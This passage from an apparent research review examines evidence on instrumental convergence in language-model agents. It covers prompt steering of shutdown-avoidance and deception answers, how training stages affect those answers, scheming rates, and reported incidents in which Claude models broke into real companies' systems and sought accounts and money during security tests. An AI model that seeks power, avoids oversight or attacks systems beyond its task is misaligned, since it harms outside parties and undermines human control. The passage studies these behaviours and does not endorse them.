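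The models' explanations suggest they were unsure who was giving the order. Opus 4.6 reasoned that an attacker could have copied the code, and that a genuine alert would have come as a system message. The researchers had no way to send Claude a system message mid-conversation. Better authentication might therefore reduce these refusals without changing the model's goals.

*SysAdmin* varies the threat and the oversight between conditions, not how precisely the task is specified. Its power-seeking score depends on a task whose limits the model mostly knows. It is also a weak test of the theorems, which mostly concern far-sighted agents, because each task lasted at most 25 turns and extra access had little time to become useful. The power-seeking rate was 8.7% in tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% in those that took five or fewer. Hard tasks may give a model more reason to seek power, but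 the model also has more time to get confused during them.

In *Understanding when and why agents scheme*, Hopman, Elstner and colleagues also varied features of the agent and its surroundings, including the stakes and the amount of oversight. In four realistic settings, they gave agents opportunities to scheme to preserve themselves, gain resources or protect their goals. According to Elstner's summary, scheming rates were close to zero without special prompting, and the highest baseline rate was 3%, for one model in one setting. Prompt passages written to encourage agency and goal-directedness could raise the rate sharply, but passages taken from real products rarely did.

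### Prompts that name the means

*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) measured how much a short addition to a prompt could change such behaviour. It used InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written scenarios about avoiding shutdown, breaking into computers, self-copying, avoiding monitoring, deception and pretending to be aligned. Models described what they would do, and another model judged whether their answers proposed or endorsed such strategies.

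One suffix encouraged the model to protect its ability to finish the task and keep control of the resources it needed. The other required the model to be transparent and accept human overrides, and forbade it to deceive or resist shutdown. The table shows how often six versions of Qwen3 gave answers that the judge classified as instrumental.

| Model | With the encouraging suffix | With the forbidding suffix |
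|---|---|---|
| 4B Base | 65.91% | 23.53% |
| 4B Instruct | 71.83% | 4.23% |
| 4B Thinking | 81.69% | 9.86% |
| 30B Base | 60.00% | 25.35% |
| 30B Instruct | 81.69% | 2.82% |
| 30B Thinking | 73.24% | 4.23% |

The numbers 4B and 30B are the models' sizes in billions of parameters. "Base" models have been trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, which may explain why the forbidding suffix worked less well on them. The larger Instruct model did better than the smaller one under that suffix, but only by about one answer in 70, and Hoscilowicz warns against reading much into differences of a few points.

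The large gaps are convincing evidence that prompts can steer what these models write. The comparison has no neutral prompt, however, so a gap of 79 points might come mostly from encouraging the behaviour, mostly from forbidding it, or from both. Steering an openly available model may also be as easy for someone who wants dangerous behaviour as for someone who wants to prevent it.

This experiment varies the instructions about acceptable means and keeps the goal in each scenario the same, so it has only a limited connection to Turner and Tadepalli's theorem about retargetable procedures. Changing the prompt clearly redirects these models, but the theorem predicts shared means when someone redirects a system between different outcomes. Here the suffix directly recommends or forbids the means. A better test would change which outcome the user wants, leave the means unmentioned, and check whether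 the model keeps choosing to stay in operation.

### Training with an automatic checker

Prompts do not change a trained model's parameters. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) instead kept the prompts fixed and compared the same model at different stages of training. They used the 76 InstrumentalEval tasks to test OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developers have released checkpoints from many stages of its training.

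That training began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate examples. The model then learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether an answer is correct, for instance by comparing it with the solution to a maths problem or running code against tests.

| Stage of training | Answers judged instrumental |
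|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 25.0% |
| After learning from pairs of answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 175 | 34.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 275 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The final rate was less than half the rate after the first stage. Tests on the individual tasks support this drop, with p-values between 0.009 and 0.03. The rate for a larger model from the same family also fell, from 35.5% after supervised fine-tuning to 22.4% at the end. So reinforcement learning didn't steadily make these models more likely to express instrumental goals.

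The peak at step 200 is less certain. More than half of the rise from 25.0% had happened before reinforcement learning began, and the rate at step 200 was well above the rates at the neighboring checkpoints. With 76 tasks, each answer changes the rate by 1.3 percentage points. A second AI judge agreed with the first on 68.75% of answers on average, but on only 55% at the peak, compared with 88% for the final model.

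The choice of threshold also makes the final drop look larger. The judge scored each answer from 0 to 1, and answers scoring at least 0.5 counted as instrumental. The average score fell by about a quarter, from 0.303 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.224 at the end. Many answers may therefore have moved from just above the threshold to just below it.

Some tasks also prompt the behaviour they are meant to measure. In one, an AI system organising a climate conference must say how it would deal with sceptics, including any steps that people might not notice at once, so a model that suggests something covert may be following the hint. Alparslan and colleagues tested whether harmful wording explained the change over training and found that it didn't, at least in the simple linear form their methods could detect. They add that a lower score could mean either that the model reasons this way less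 or that it expresses such reasoning less.

This experiment comes closest of those here to varying a reward, because it tracks the effects of applying one during training. The checker gives a definite score but leaves out nearly everything else people care about, so the designers' specification is incomplete. Yet the answers didn't become steadily more instrumental. One likely reason is that a model earns no reward on a maths problem for avoiding shutdown or acquiring computers.

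The result doesn't contradict the theorems on optimal policies. The theorems compare many reward functions in an environment where the agent's choices affect its future, while this study examined one training process and tested the model by having it write about imagined situations. But the result is evidence against the simpler prediction that any reinforcement learning will make a language model more power-seeking.

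### Assigned tasks without stated limits

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The prompts said the model had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected. None of the prompts stated which systems the model was allowed to attack.

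Anthropic found that the models pursued their tasks recklessly and tended to explain away evidence that they had reached the real internet. It found no sign that they were pursuing goals of their own, and no attempt to hide what they had done. One model, Claude Mythos 5, looked for accounts and money that it needed for its plan. This was instrumental resource acquisition, since the final goal was to complete the exercise.

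The models showed little sign of trying to stay in operation. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command to end it didn't work. It tried seven more times during the session, and meanwhile broke into someone else's system. An internal research model also attacked outsiders after losing its target. When Anthropic replayed that moment and offered the model a way to quit without penalty, it always quit within four turns. In both cases, a working way to stop would probably have helped more than any measure against self-preservation.

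Clearer information about permission also helped. Anthropic replayed part of the incident involving Claude Opus 4.7, which had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. The model interacted with the company's system in about 69% of replays. Adding more evidence that the company was real left the rate at about 67%. A notice on the system prohibiting access lowered it to 23%, and most of the remaining interactions were read-only. An explicit note from the operator lowered the rate to zero.

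This fits the account of ambiguous instructions better than Mythos 5's behaviour does. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but didn't noticeably change its actions. Only an unambiguous statement stopped it from using the real service it had planned to misuse. The omission in its prompt doesn't excuse its behaviour, because people don't normally have to tell an agent that strangers' computers are off limits.

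The incidents involve an incomplete instruction, which is closest to designer's ignorance. The instruction left out outsiders' systems, just as the robot's reward left out the town's river. But nobody varied the models' reward functions, and the incidents don't test how many goals would favour the same means. They show that a narrow task can be enough to make a trained system seek resources and harm others, which Palisade's harmless quiz couldn't show.

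It is uncertain how often this would happen elsewhere. In 150 simulated runs of a similar exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than normal because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models also took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

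Precise instructions can also lose their effect during a long task. Anthropic replayed Mythos 5 sessions that had originally lasted between 10 and 34 hours, inserting a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read. It stopped in 55% when one turn of its own work followed the reminder, and in 40% when three turns did.
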